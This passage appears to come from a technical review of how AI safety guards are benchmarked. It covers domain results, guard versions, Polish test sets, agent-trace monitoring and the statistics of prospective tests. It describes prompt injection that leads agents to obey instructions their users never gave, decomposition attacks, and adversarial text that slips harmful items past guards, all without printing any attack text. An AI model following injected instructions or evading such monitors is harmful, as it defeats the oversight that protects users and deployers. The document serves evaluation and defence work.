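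| Human resources | 79.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 | 77.7 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Finance | 90.4 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 75.4 | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Law | 80.2 | 76.4 | 71.0 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 56.6 |
| Education | 80.0 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Code generation | 63.8 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 63.5 | 51.0 | 39.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 85.0 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 83.5 |

No guard does best in every domain. LLM Guard, which uses GPT-4o, does best on social media, and the paper suggests it suits informal text. Granite Guardian does well in human resources, finance and education, where the language is more formal. A guard that does well in one part of a domain, such as private messages on social media, usually does well in other parts too.

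The benchmark has about equal numbers of harmful and benign items, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 66.7. Only six of the 19 guards average higher over the eight domains. Most of the others flag sparingly rather than indiscriminately. On social media, precision averages 0.70 across all 19 guards, but recall averages only 0.48.

A guard that isn't working can also have an F1 near 50. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has an F1 between 46 and 52 in every column of the paper's results, with a recall between 44% and 53%. Flagging half of all items at random would give similar scores. Kang and colleagues use its average F1 of 48.5, against 42.3 for the 8-billion-parameter version, as evidence that small guards can match large ones. This is weak evidence, because on a balanced test, random flagging can get a higher F1 than a guard that flags few items but is usually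 right.

### Newer versions of the same guard

Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on the items built from Instagram's rules. Average F1 over 23 risk categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. Most of the progress was on harms that the early versions largely missed, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 and then fell to 0.734. They conclude that newer versions cover more risks but don't always improve on common ones.

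That conclusion fits Instagram, which Meta owns, better than the other domains. Llama Guard 2 has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 in every domain in the table except social media. The gap is widest on items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where recall dropped from 60.2% to 3.4%. Meta may have narrowed what the guard treats as a privacy violation, or the newer model may apply a similar rule less well. Either change could lower F1, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

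In law, Llama Guard 2's lead over Llama Guard 4 means very little. It caught 86.6% of the harmful legal items, but its F1 was 62.2. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, these figures imply it also flagged about nine in ten benign ones. Llama Guard 4 probably flagged more than half of the benign items, though many of its flags may be correct under its policy, which covers specialised legal advice. Llama Guard 4 also blocked over half the routine tasks in LatchBio's biology test, so it may have trouble with specialist subjects beyond law.

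### Conversations and altered prompts

Most guards did better on conversations than on single requests. Kang and colleagues tested this in code generation and cybersecurity, leaving out five guards with very low scores. Of the other 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity. The average gain was over five points, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the extra context.

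For code, much of the gain may come from how the items were made. The generating model had to write a function with a hidden vulnerability and describe it without words that suggest danger. The description alone therefore gives a guard little evidence of the vulnerability, but a guard given the conversation also has the vulnerable code as input.

Attacks change the ranking again. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five strong guards had all caught, added text designed to mislead a guard, and counted how many then got through. Granite Guardian 5B, which does well on the ordinary items, let through 93% on average. WildGuard let through 20% on average, ranging from 4% in finance to 36% on the GDPR items.

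### What generated items can and can't show

Generated items let a tester cover a thousand rules, many of which would rarely come up in a sample of real traffic. But the accuracy of the labels depends on whether the generating model followed its prompt, because each item is labeled harmful or benign according to whether the prompt asked for a violation or a safe purpose. If a small edit meant to make a request safe leaves it harmful, the test counts a correct flag as a false positive.

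The domains also differ in how their items were made, which makes it hard to compare a guard's F1 in finance with its F1 on social media. In finance and law, a model wrote the benign requests separately, as long, realistic questions, rather than by editing the harmful ones. These may be easier to classify than near-copies of harmful requests. The model also reworded the harmful requests to sound socially beneficial and avoid openly harmful language, which may make them harder to detect. The highest F1 is 90.4 in finance and 79.2 in any part of the social media domain, but this difference doesn't show that financial harms are easier to detect.

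For conversations in finance and law, the team kept only the exchanges in which OpenAI's o4-mini had answered the request. This makes sense for a test of harmful responses, but it removes the requests that this one model recognised as harmful. Most of the policies also come from Western institutions and global platforms, a limitation noted in the paper. The number of items in a domain does not show how common its harms are in a real service.

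### Four Polish sets with different benign items

Baszta's results on four external Polish sets show how much the benign items matter. Górski and colleagues used the sets that had passed their contamination audit and kept Baszta's thresholds the same for all four. They tuned Baszta's and Sójka's thresholds on the same mixed data.

| Test set | Benign items | Baszta F1 | Baszta false-positive rate | Sójka F1 | Sójka false-positive rate |
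|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD | Posts without cyberbullying | 0.671 | 10.2% | 0.438 | 8.7% |
| HateCheck-PL | Deliberate near-misses for hate speech | 0.644 | 33.4% | 0.767 | 66.1% |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | Harmless prompts, machine-translated | 0.562 | 35.7% | 0.475 | 19.7% |
| BAN-PL | Posts that moderators left up | 0.667 | 85.5% | 0.754 | 23.0% |

(PolyGuardPrompts-PL is unrelated to Poly-Guard.)

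The same thresholds gave a false-positive rate of 5.5% on ordinary safe text, so Baszta doesn't flag everything. The posts that moderators left up in BAN-PL are often full of swearing and insults, the kind of language Baszta was trained to detect.

In a second comparison in the same report, a flag in any category counts on every set, and Baszta's false-positive rate still ranges from 10.9% to 85.5%. Scoring differences are therefore not the main cause of the range, though they could explain part of it in the first comparison, where only hate flags count on KLEJ CBD and HateCheck-PL but flags in any category count on the other two sets.

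Scoring can greatly change the results for individual groups of posts, though. HateCheck-PL includes posts with profanity but no hate. Baszta's hate category correctly left 93% of these unflagged, but Baszta flagged 96% of them under at least one category. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the service allows swearing.

Baszta and Sójka each have the higher F1 on two test sets, which Górski and colleagues attribute to differences in the guards' training. Baszta was trained to detect harmful language, which is roughly what KLEJ CBD and PolyGuardPrompts-PL test. The task in BAN-PL is to predict whether a moderator would remove a post. Sójka's training is closer to that task because it used Polish texts labelled by volunteers, including social media posts. Górski and colleagues also considered whether BAN-PL's labels were to blame for Baszta's false alarms, but Sójka's much better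 result shows that a guard can do well on those labels.

This explanation is plausible for BAN-PL, where Sójka has both a higher F1 and a far lower false-positive rate. If about half of the posts are harmful, which fits the reported figures, flagging every post would give about the same F1 as Baszta. The explanation is weaker for HateCheck-PL, where Sójka leads but also wrongly flags two-thirds of the benign posts. The guards also differ in their base models, training data and loss functions, and nobody has trained otherwise identical guards on the two objectives. The results better support Górski and colleagues' warning that one F1 score for all four sets would have hidden the split.

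### From single messages to agent traces

The difference between domains is even larger when a guard has to judge an agent's actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 traces covering two kinds of misuse in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection, the agent follows a harmful instruction in something it reads, such as an email.

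The guards scored the risk of the conversation so far at each of the agent's messages, and the highest score became the score for the trace. The recall figures below use a threshold that flags no more than 10% of benign traces.

| Guard | Decomposition AUROC | Decomposition recall | Injection AUROC | Injection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 83.4% | 0.803 | 49.1% |
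| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policy | 0.928 | 89.5% | 0.802 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.897 | 69.3% | 0.634 | 24.2% |

Replacing Llama Guard 4's categories with the benchmark's own policy helped slightly on decomposition and left the AUROC on injection unchanged. Pramod and colleagues explain that the guards screen for harmful content, and that no category covers an assistant following an instruction its user never gave. An injected instruction to send a file to a stranger may contain nothing that looks harmful. They also tested whether the format of the traces hurt the guards' performance, but presenting every message separately changed the AUROC by at most 0.019.

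Policy scope may still be the cause despite the lack of improvement. Llama Guard 4 may not have applied the supplied policy, as sometimes happens with guards, or the policy may not have described this failure clearly enough.

The benign traces are also much harder to classify in the injection test, because every one contains the malicious instruction, which the agent ignores. The benign traces for decomposition are ordinary tasks. Pramod and colleagues also made harder benign traces for decomposition by copying harmful ones up to the first harmful step and having the agent refuse there. Against these, Llama Guard 4's AUROC was 0.813, and it flagged 31% of them at the threshold that flagged at most 10% of ordinary benign traces. The harder benign traces lowered its AUROC almost as much as the switch to injection did, so they could explain much of the injection result too.

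Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, could still separate the injection traces when its prompt asked about the agent's latest action, reaching an AUROC of 0.985. It scored 0.521, barely above chance, when the prompt asked about the intention behind the whole conversation. Rating the whole conversation doesn't work because the conversation contains the malicious instruction whether or not the agent obeys it.

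In agent traces, the timing of a flag also matters. The benchmark defines a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the goal. Even at the best threshold for timing, Llama Guard 4's first flag fell inside this window in only 41.6% of harmful decomposition traces. For the general-purpose models, most mistimed flags came too early. Of 21 early flags checked, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, so some early flags could be useful warnings.

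One Gemma model wrote all the agents' new messages and simulated the results of their tool use, which may make the traces unusually uniform. Pramod and colleagues tested two guards built mainly for chat, before recent guards designed for agent traces came out. The newer guards may do much better.

### Combining domains into one score

Combining results from several domains into one score requires a rule, and the choice of rule can change which guard ranks first. The three invented guards below have the same false-positive rate in every domain and differ only in recall. The test has 800 harmful chat prompts, 100 harmful finance prompts and 100 harmful agent traces.

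| | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat recall | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Finance recall | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Agent recall | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Pooled recall | **0.87** | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.68 | **0.72** | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 | 0.67 | **0.70** |
| Worst domain | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.68** |

Pooling treats all 1,000 items as one test, so chat makes up 80% of the result. This is reasonable if the items are a random sample of the harmful material the service receives, but usually the proportions only reflect how many items the benchmark's developers could find or generate.

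The unweighted mean gives each domain the same influence, so it depends on how the developers drew the boundaries between domains. Splitting finance into banking and insurance, for example, would double finance's weight. A very good result in one domain can also make up for a very bad one in another, which is how guard B wins.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores from n domains and takes the nth root. An increase from 0.40 to 0.44 counts as much as one from 0.80 to 0.88, because both are 10% gains. Guards with uneven results therefore score lower, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

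The worst-domain score is useful if attackers can choose where to attack, or if a failure in any domain would be unacceptable. Its main weakness is that noise lowers it. Suppose a guard's true recall is 80% in each of eight domains and each test has 100 harmful items. The standard error is 4 points, and the lowest of the eight results will on average be about 1.4 standard errors below the true recall, or around 74%. Adding more domains lowers the expected score further, even if the guard is equally good in all of them.

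In Poly-Guard, the order of two guards depends on whether they are compared by mean or worst-domain F1. LLM Guard has a slightly higher unweighted mean over the eight domains (70.3) than Aegis Defensive (69.9). But Aegis Defensive scores higher in its worst domain (52.1) than LLM Guard does in its own (49.0). Both differences are too small to justify choosing one guard over the other.

### Matching the weights to the service

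The weights should come from the service that will use the guard. Let h_d be the share of the service's harmful items that fall in domain d, and b_d the share of its benign items. If r_d and f_d are the guard's recall and false-positive rate in that domain, the overall rates are

R = Σ h_d × r_d and F = Σ b_d × f_d.

The two sets of weights can be very different. A bank's assistant may get mostly account questions from honest customers, while most of its harmful prompts are injection attempts. Precision and F1 should then be calculated from R, F and the overall share of harmful items.

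For the three invented guards, overall recall under different weights is:

| Harmful items in chat / finance / agent traces | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | **0.87** | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.63 | **0.88** | 0.70 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.56 | 0.50 | **0.69** |

The weights for benign items matter just as much. Baszta's false-positive rate is 10.9% on KLEJ CBD and 85.5% on BAN-PL when a flag in any category counts. If 90% of a site's benign posts resemble those in KLEJ CBD and the rest resemble those in BAN-PL, Baszta would flag about 18% of benign posts. If the proportions were reversed, it would flag about 78%.

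Frequency alone is a poor guide when some misses are much worse than others. If c_d is the harm caused by a miss in domain d, the quantity to minimise is Σ h_d × c_d × (1 − r_d), at an acceptable false-positive rate. Since this harm is hard to estimate, a deployer may prefer to set a minimum recall for the most dangerous domains and compare averages only among the guards that reach it.

Past traffic can also mislead, because attackers may move to whichever domain the guard handles worst. A new service has no past traffic at all. In either case, the deployer can compare the guards under several plausible sets of domain weights. If one guard leads under all of them, the choice of guard doesn't depend on the exact weights. Here each guard leads under one mix, so the deployer would need a better estimate of where the harmful items will come from.

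## How is a prospective test built, and how large must it be?

A prospective test avoids much of the work of repairing a test that guards may have learned from, such as rewriting old items or comparing exposed guards with unexposed ones. The tester first freezes the guards, then settles the items, labels and analysis rules independently of them, using material the guards couldn't have seen. This takes more effort than running a public benchmark, mainly because harmful prompts are rare in real traffic and careful labelling requires several people.

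### Four kinds of unseen test

Developers call several kinds of test "held-out" or "unseen", but they rule out different problems.

| Kind of test | Where the items come from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random test split | A random part of the pool that also supplied the training data | Whether the guard works outside that pool |
| Out-of-distribution set | A different source, subject, language or style | Whether the guard has seen the items, since many of these sets are public |
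| Private set | Any source, so long as nobody publishes the items | Whether the developer tuned the guard on them or wrote them to suit it |
| Prospective test | Items collected or written after the freeze, under rules fixed in advance | Whether the result will hold for other material or later attacks |

These categories can overlap. For example, a developer can keep a random split private, and a prospective test should stay private until the tester has run it.

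*Enmo Safety* (2026), which tests safety measures placed around ordinary language models, describes a test set that is almost prospective. The team fixed all its other splits first, then drew 290 items it had not used at any earlier stage, which prevented tuning on the test. But the items came from existing benchmarks, so the language models may have seen them in training.

### The steps

1. Freeze every guard, including its weights, prompt template, policy text and threshold. A provider can change a hosted guard without notice, so record its version and the date, and run a few fixed items at the start and end to check that the verdicts haven't changed.
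2. Write down the hypotheses, the main metric, the treatment of unusable outputs and the reasons for excluding an item. Give a dated copy to someone outside the project.
3. Collect or write the items after the freeze.
4. Have annotators label the items without seeing any guard's verdicts.
5. Run each guard once. If some requests fail, repeat only those, under a rule written in step 2.
6. Publish the results for every guard and metric named in step 2, including the unfavourable ones.
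7. Retire the set, or renew it with new items written to the same specification. Once the items are public, developers can train on them.

A tester also needs a separate practice set, because the code that connects each guard to the test usually has bugs at first. Fixing those bugs on the real items would break the rule that each guard runs only once. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) solves this problem for a benchmark of Thai legal questions by holding back 500 questions for a public leaderboard and releasing a validation set with the same structure.

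### New dates and old content

A recent date doesn't make an item's content new. The questions in NitiBench+ come from past court decisions, including one from 2014, so a language model could have been trained on text about a case long before the benchmark appeared. A prompt that a user sent last week could also contain a jailbreak template from 2023. The tester therefore has to run the overlap checks on new items too, at least against public datasets.

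How a tester selects recent items also matters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. From April to June, Sangfor monitored live traffic for threats that got past the guard and selected six of them. Three were new styles of jailbreak, and three were kinds of harm that the guard hadn't addressed.

These threats were found after the guard was in use, which makes them valuable for finding its weaknesses. Sangfor chose them because the guard had missed them, so they can't provide a fair estimate of its recall. They also can't be used to compare it fairly with other guards, since nobody searched the traffic for threats that those guards would miss.

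### How a private set leaks

Testing a hosted guard requires sending the items to the provider's servers, where the provider may store them. Keeping the correct labels secret protects the set only partly, because the provider can label the items itself. After a single run, the set may therefore no longer be private from that provider. Using a hosted language model to write or label the items also discloses them to that model's provider.

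The tester can reduce the risk by running open-weight guards locally first, then sending the items to hosted guards in one batch, under an agreement that the provider won't keep them. Reserving some items that never go to any outside service also helps. If a hosted guard later improves much more on the disclosed items than on the reserved ones, disclosure is a likely reason.

### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's reserved set

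Oblakov and colleagues followed several of these steps. Before developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, they reserved 156 Russian dialogues, each with a user's request and an assistant's reply. They ran the finished guard on these dialogues once and made no changes afterwards. Their three other internal test sets had influenced which versions of the guard they kept, and they hadn't recorded how often they used each set.

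| | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, all of them attacks or harmful | 142 of 156 | 91.0% | 85.5–94.6% |
| Harmful replies | 66 of 85 | 77.6% | 67.7–85.2% |
| Safe replies | 40 of 71 | 56.3% | 44.8–67.3% |

The guard wrongly flagged more than half of the safe replies, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on two of the development sets. The difference is too large to be due to chance. A change in the software can't explain it either, because the same run reproduced all 18 earlier summary scores on the development sets. The guard's F1 on the reserved replies was 0.691, slightly below the 0.705 it would have got by flagging all of them.

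Oblakov and colleagues suggest that the style of the replies explains the result. The safe replies continue a role-play that began as a jailbreak attempt, but contain nothing harmful. The development sets may have had few replies like that, so we can't tell from this result how much repeated use of those sets had inflated the scores on them. The result does show that a false-positive rate of 4.3% on one set of replies is a poor guide to the rate on another.

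The set has other limits. The developer wrote it before training began, and it contains no benign requests. Oblakov and colleagues used it to filter the training data but left it out of their later scan for overlap. The filtering had missed many overlapping prompts in Aegis 2.0, so some of this set's items may also overlap with the training data. The set is best described as a held-out set that the developer used once. Even so, it revealed a serious weakness, which Oblakov and colleagues published.

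### AgentPolicyForge's held-out scenarios

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) did more to separate the training and test material in *AgentPolicyForge*. Their guard checks each action that an AI agent proposes against a written policy, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. They generated training data from 698 simulated scenarios and test cases from 254 others. Scenarios whose names differ only in a final number form a group. Of the test scenarios, 187 belong to groups that also appear in the training pool. The other 67, which they call out-of-domain, belong to groups that don't.

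Shang and colleagues removed cases that were effectively the same as a case in another split, even when the wording differed. No test request appeared word for word in the released training data, though one policy clause did. A human reviewer checked every test label proposed by a language model. In a later review of 100 test episodes, a reviewer who couldn't see the labels or any model's verdicts agreed with the labels on 98 episodes.

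The out-of-domain cases were no harder than the others. The trained guard missed 8.2% of violating episodes in the familiar groups and 7.9% in the new ones. Before training, the same model missed 19.6% and 17.1%, respectively. Both sets use the same simulated world, the same ten policy families and the same templates, so the new groups may not be very different from the familiar ones.

VIOLA, a benchmark of recorded traces from systems with several agents, was much harder. The trained guard missed 18.8% of the violating traces and blocked at least one action in 12 of the 18 compliant ones. So many compliant traces were affected partly because each trace has about 15 actions, any of which can cause a false alarm. Shang and colleagues had used feedback from the test when writing the code that connects their guard to VIOLA, so the test wasn't fully held out.

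The results of Shang and colleagues show why the operating point needs to be fixed in advance. The guard can respond at several levels, including "verify" and "block", and the main results count only "block" as stopping an action. Under this rule, a guard trained with an expanding collection of attack strategies missed 44 of 535 violating episodes, while a guard trained with a fixed collection missed 58. If "verify" also counts as stopping the action, they missed 16 and 15, respectively. A team that chose the rule after seeing the results could have claimed a large benefit or none. Shang and colleagues fixed their thresholds beforehand and report the results under both rules.

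The rules for handling unusable outputs also need to be set before the run. In the evaluation, a guard's answer that couldn't be read counted as allowing the action. One hosted model that returned empty answers was run again with a higher output limit. Both choices are sensible, but a tester who makes them during the run could easily favor one guard over another.

This isn't a prospective test either. The same team built the guard and the test, and a Claude model proposed the agents' actions, the training labels and the test labels. Two hosted models also judged the test cases for comparison, so the companies hosting them have presumably received the cases.

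### Has anyone run an independent prospective test?

No fully independent prospective test of several guards seems to have been published by October 2026, though one may exist that has had little attention. Young's test on new prompts comes closest, since he works at a university and not for any of the guards' developers. But he doesn't describe a protocol fixed before the run, and only ten of the new prompts are benign. LatchBio's test also came from outside the guards' developers, but it is small and covers only biology.

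### How many harmful items?

The number of harmful items determines how precisely a test can measure recall. If r is the expected recall and d the margin of error that the tester will accept, the number needed for a 95% interval is approximately

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d².

Estimating a recall near 0.85 to within 3 points with 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 544 harmful items. If 2% of prompts are harmful, the tester would need to label about 27,200 random prompts to find that many.

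| Margin of error | Harmful items | Random prompts, if 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 196 | 9,800 |
| ±3 points | 544 | 27,200 |
| ±2 points | 1,225 | 61,250 |
| ±1 point | 4,898 | 244,900 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The same formula applies to each domain or category that needs its own result, so measuring recall to within 3 points in each of eight domains takes about 4,350 harmful items in total if recall is similar in all of them.

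After the run, the Wilson interval is a better choice than the simple "estimate plus or minus a margin" that this formula assumes. For an observed rate p on n items, with z = 1.96, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The two methods nearly agree when n is large and p is not close to 0 or 1. They differ most on small sets with extreme results. For example, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged all 22 prompt injections in its reserved set. The simple method gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 22 items leave no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 85% to 100%.

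Benign items need a separate sample-size calculation. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes around 1,520 benign items. Random traffic easily supplies that many, because nearly every prompt in it is benign.

### Written prompts or real traffic?

Testers can write prompts or sample them from real use. Writing them makes it easy to include 544 harmful prompts and to cover rare harms, but the prompts reflect what the writers thought of. Writers also tend to make the benign prompts tricky, which helps find weaknesses but gives a higher false-positive rate than ordinary users would experience.

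Random traffic gives a realistic false-positive rate but contains few harmful prompts. Wróbel and colleagues used a sample of 3,000 Polish prompts, of which annotators confirmed 1.4% to 2.5% as harmful, depending on the guard and its policy. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the annotators labelled only prompts that at least one guard had flagged. Recall is unknown for the same reason. Real prompts can also contain personal information, which makes them hard to publish.

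To estimate recall, a tester can label every prompt that any guard flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose several guards together flag 3,000 of the 27,200 prompts, and 500 of these are harmful. The tester labels 2,000 of the other 24,200 prompts and finds four harmful ones, so the 24,200 probably include about 48. A guard that caught 440 harmful prompts then has an estimated recall of 440/548, or 80%.

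This plan needs 5,000 labels instead of 27,200, but the result is much less certain. Because the count of four is so small, the number of harmful prompts that no guard flagged could be from about 13 to 124. The guard's recall could therefore be from 71% to 86%, even before allowing for chance in the rest of the sample.

It is more practical for most testers to measure recall on prompts they write themselves and the false-positive rate on random traffic, then calculate precision from these two rates and the share of harmful prompts in traffic. The recall estimate will be wrong if real attackers write differently from the testers, but a small sample of real harmful prompts can at least show whether the difference is large.

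### Comparing two guards on the same items

When two guards judge the same items, the items on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b is the number of items that only the first guard gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Shang and colleagues report the counts needed to apply the test to their two trained guards. Among the 535 violating episodes in familiar groups, 15 were caught only by the guard trained with the expanding collection, and one was caught only by the other guard. The statistic is (15 − 1)² / (15 + 1) = 12.25, and an exact version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

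An unpaired analysis, which treats the two results as if they came from separate tests, would not have detected the difference. The first guard missed 8.2% and the second 10.8%, and the unpaired 95% interval for the gap runs from 6.1 points in favour of the first guard to 0.9 points in favour of the second. The paired test is more sensitive because the guards agree on most episodes, both easy and hard.

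In the new groups, the first guard caught two episodes that the second missed, and the second caught none that the first missed. With so few differences, the χ² formula is unreliable. The exact test treats each difference as a coin toss and gives a p-value of 0.5, so these episodes provide almost no evidence about which guard is better.

Detecting a small difference in recall between two guards takes more items than measuring either guard's recall. Suppose their recalls are 85% and 88%, and they give different verdicts on 12% of harmful items. A paired test, which runs both guards on the same items, needs about 1,040 harmful items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing each guard on a separate set would take about 2,030 items per guard. The share of differing verdicts is hard to guess in advance, but the practice set can provide an estimate.

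### Many guards, many comparisons

Ten guards form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 90%. Young uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 45 = 0.0011. This correction is conservative when the comparisons overlap, as they do when every guard judges the same prompts.

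The p-value of 0.0005 from the previous example would pass that threshold. It would fail in a comparison of all 35 guards in Oblakov and colleagues' suite, because testing all 595 pairs lowers the threshold to 0.00008. Oblakov and colleagues report no corrected comparisons or intervals for differences between guards, and warn that some of their rankings depend on a few thousandths of a point.

A tester can keep the threshold reasonable by naming the important comparisons in advance. Comparing one guard with each of the other 34 gives a threshold of 0.0015. The correction also means the test must be larger. In the example of guards with recalls of 85% and 88%, the number of harmful items needed rises from about 1,040 to 2,240 at Young's threshold.

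### Translations and templates

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Test sets often contain several versions of one request, and a guard that catches one version will probably catch the others. In *Enmo Safety*, the 40 items from JailbreakBench are eight requests, each placed in five attack formats. Oblakov and colleagues' 2,756 altered harmful requests come from only 345 originals. Their English and Russian injection sets contain the same attacks, so they aren't separate evidence.

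If each request has m versions, and ρ is the correlation between the guard's results on versions of the same request, then n items are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 JailbreakBench items are worth about 13. A tester who wanted the equivalent of 544 independent harmful items would need about 1,630 of this kind, made from 326 requests.

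The correlation is usually unknown, but resampling by cluster avoids the need to estimate it. The tester puts all versions of a request into one cluster, then draws clusters at random with replacement until the new sample has as many clusters as the original test. Each time a cluster is drawn, all its items go into the new sample. The tester calculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two guards, the tester scores both on every new sample and records the difference.

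HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall on the altered requests was 87.7% in the internal harness. Treating the items as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the guard classified every version of a request the same way, the margin would be 3.5 points. The true margin is probably in between, because some alterations were much harder for the guard than others.

Clustering sometimes matters very little. When Shang and colleagues resampled by scenario instead of by episode, the interval for the difference between their two guards widened only slightly, from [−4.1, −1.3] to [−4.2, −1.2] points. The improvement was spread over 14 scenarios, none of which accounted for more than two net corrections. The interval covers only chance in the choice of test cases. Retraining the same guards could give a different result, and Shang and colleagues trained each only once.

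### Errors in the labels

More items reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct wrong labels. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) inspected some of their guard's errors on five prompt benchmarks and concluded that "a meaningful share" came from ambiguous or questionable labels. One benchmark labelled a request to find a hit man as safe. Others labelled harmless remarks as unsafe, such as a question about whether someone was doing well today. Some of these remarks came from longer conversations in Aegis 2.0, whose annotators saw the rest of the conversation when they labelled them.

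The examples are convincing, but Zaratiana and colleagues don't say how many errors they inspected or what share had questionable labels. They also looked only at cases where the guard disagreed with the label, and correcting those labels can only raise the guard's score. Some verdicts counted as correct must also match a wrong label. A fairer check would have annotators relabel a random sample of all items without seeing the verdicts, then rescore every guard.

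Label errors limit how small a difference a test can detect. Suppose 5% of the 544 items labelled harmful are actually benign. A perfect guard would pass those 27 items and get a measured recall of 95%. If one guard flags all 27 and another passes them all, the first guard's measured recall will be 5 points too high relative to the second's. That error is larger than the 3-point margin the test was designed for, and making the test ten times as large would not reduce it.

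Labelling errors can do much more damage in random traffic. Suppose annotators correctly label all 544 harmful prompts among the 27,200 but also mark 1% of the benign ones as harmful. That adds 267 benign prompts, so a third of the prompts labelled harmful are benign. A guard with a true recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a recall of only 57%, if it flagged the mislabelled prompts at the same 1% rate as other benign ones. A second annotator who checked every prompt the first marked as harmful would catch most of these errors, with only 811 extra judgements.

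Unclear rules can cause errors that a second annotator would repeat. *Enmo Safety* found that its automatic judge had counted summarising an injected instruction as obeying it, which accounted for most of the apparent attacks on one model. For benign items, the paper had relied on refusal-detection software, which agreed with a language-model judge barely more often than chance (kappa 0.05). The team changed the rules and judged every condition again, because results under the old and new rules weren't comparable. In a prospective test, annotators should look for such problems in the practice set, before anyone labels the real items.

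## How should the results be set out so that readers can interpret them?

Results are clearer when the tester separates them into four groups: reruns that readers can compare with published figures, benchmarks with known exposure, benchmarks with unknown exposure, and prospective tests. Within each group, the tester divides the results by domain and by whether the guard's declared policy covers the items. Leaderboards usually average a guard's results over several tests instead, even when those tests support very different conclusions.

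An average can hide large differences between tests. *UniGuard* (2026) presents a small guard that beats the smallest Qwen3Guard by an average of 45 F1 points on three tests. The gains are 57 points on agent traces, and 61 and 18 points on two tests with written policies. Among the specialised rivals, AgentDoG-4B does best on the agent traces but worse on the policy tests. PolicyGuard-4B does well on one of the policy tests but fails on the agent traces.

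An average can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Górski and colleagues tried two changes to Baszta's training that raised its macro F1 on validation data resembling the training data, but lowered it on data from other sources. A developer who chose by validation score would have picked the version that did worst on the other data.

### Two guards and one average

Suppose a bank is choosing between two fictional guards, Alder and Birch. An independent laboratory runs both on two public benchmarks, K and U, and on a prospective test. Each guard's threshold is the same in all three tests.

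| F1 | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark K | 0.955 | 0.860 |
| Benchmark U | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Prospective test | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| Average | **0.869** | 0.848 |

Alder leads on the average, but its developer trained it on K's sibling split. Birch's developer published its fine-tuning data, and the laboratory found no overlap with K. Without K, Birch leads on the average, 0.841 to 0.825. Neither developer's documents make clear whether its guard was exposed to U.

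### The same results in groups

Reruns of published results come first because they check the setup. Both developers had published an F1 on K, 0.957 for Alder and 0.860 for Birch. The laboratory used the developers' settings on the same rows and got 0.955 and 0.860. The close match suggests that both adapters work properly.

The table below covers the other three groups. K counts as a benchmark with known exposure because at least one guard in the comparison learned from it. Each entry gives the number and percentage of items flagged, with a 95% Wilson interval for the percentage. The percentage is recall for harmful items and the false-positive rate for benign items.

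| Group and domain | Items | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exposure (K), chat | Harmful, in-policy | 351/360, 98% (95–99) | 312/360, 87% (83–90) |
| | Harmful, out-of-policy | 29/40, 73% (57–84) | 8/40, 20% (10–35) |
| | Benign | 16/400, 4.0% (2.5–6.4) | 24/400, 6.0% (4.1–8.8) |
| Unknown exposure (U), chat | Harmful, in-policy | 220/240, 92% (87–95) | 218/240, 91% (87–94) |
| | Harmful, out-of-policy | 10/40, 25% (14–40) | 8/40, 20% (10–35) |
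| | Benign | 12/280, 4.3% (2.5–7.3) | 14/280, 5.0% (3.0–8.2) |
| Unknown exposure (U), finance | Harmful, in-policy | 86/100, 86% (78–91) | 93/100, 93% (86–97) |
| | Harmful, out-of-policy | 4/20, 20% (8–42) | 5/20, 25% (11–47) |
| | Benign | 8/120, 6.7% (3.4–12.6) | 10/120, 8.3% (4.6–14.7) |
| Prospective, chat | Harmful, in-policy | 246/300, 82% (77–86) | 264/300, 88% (84–91) |
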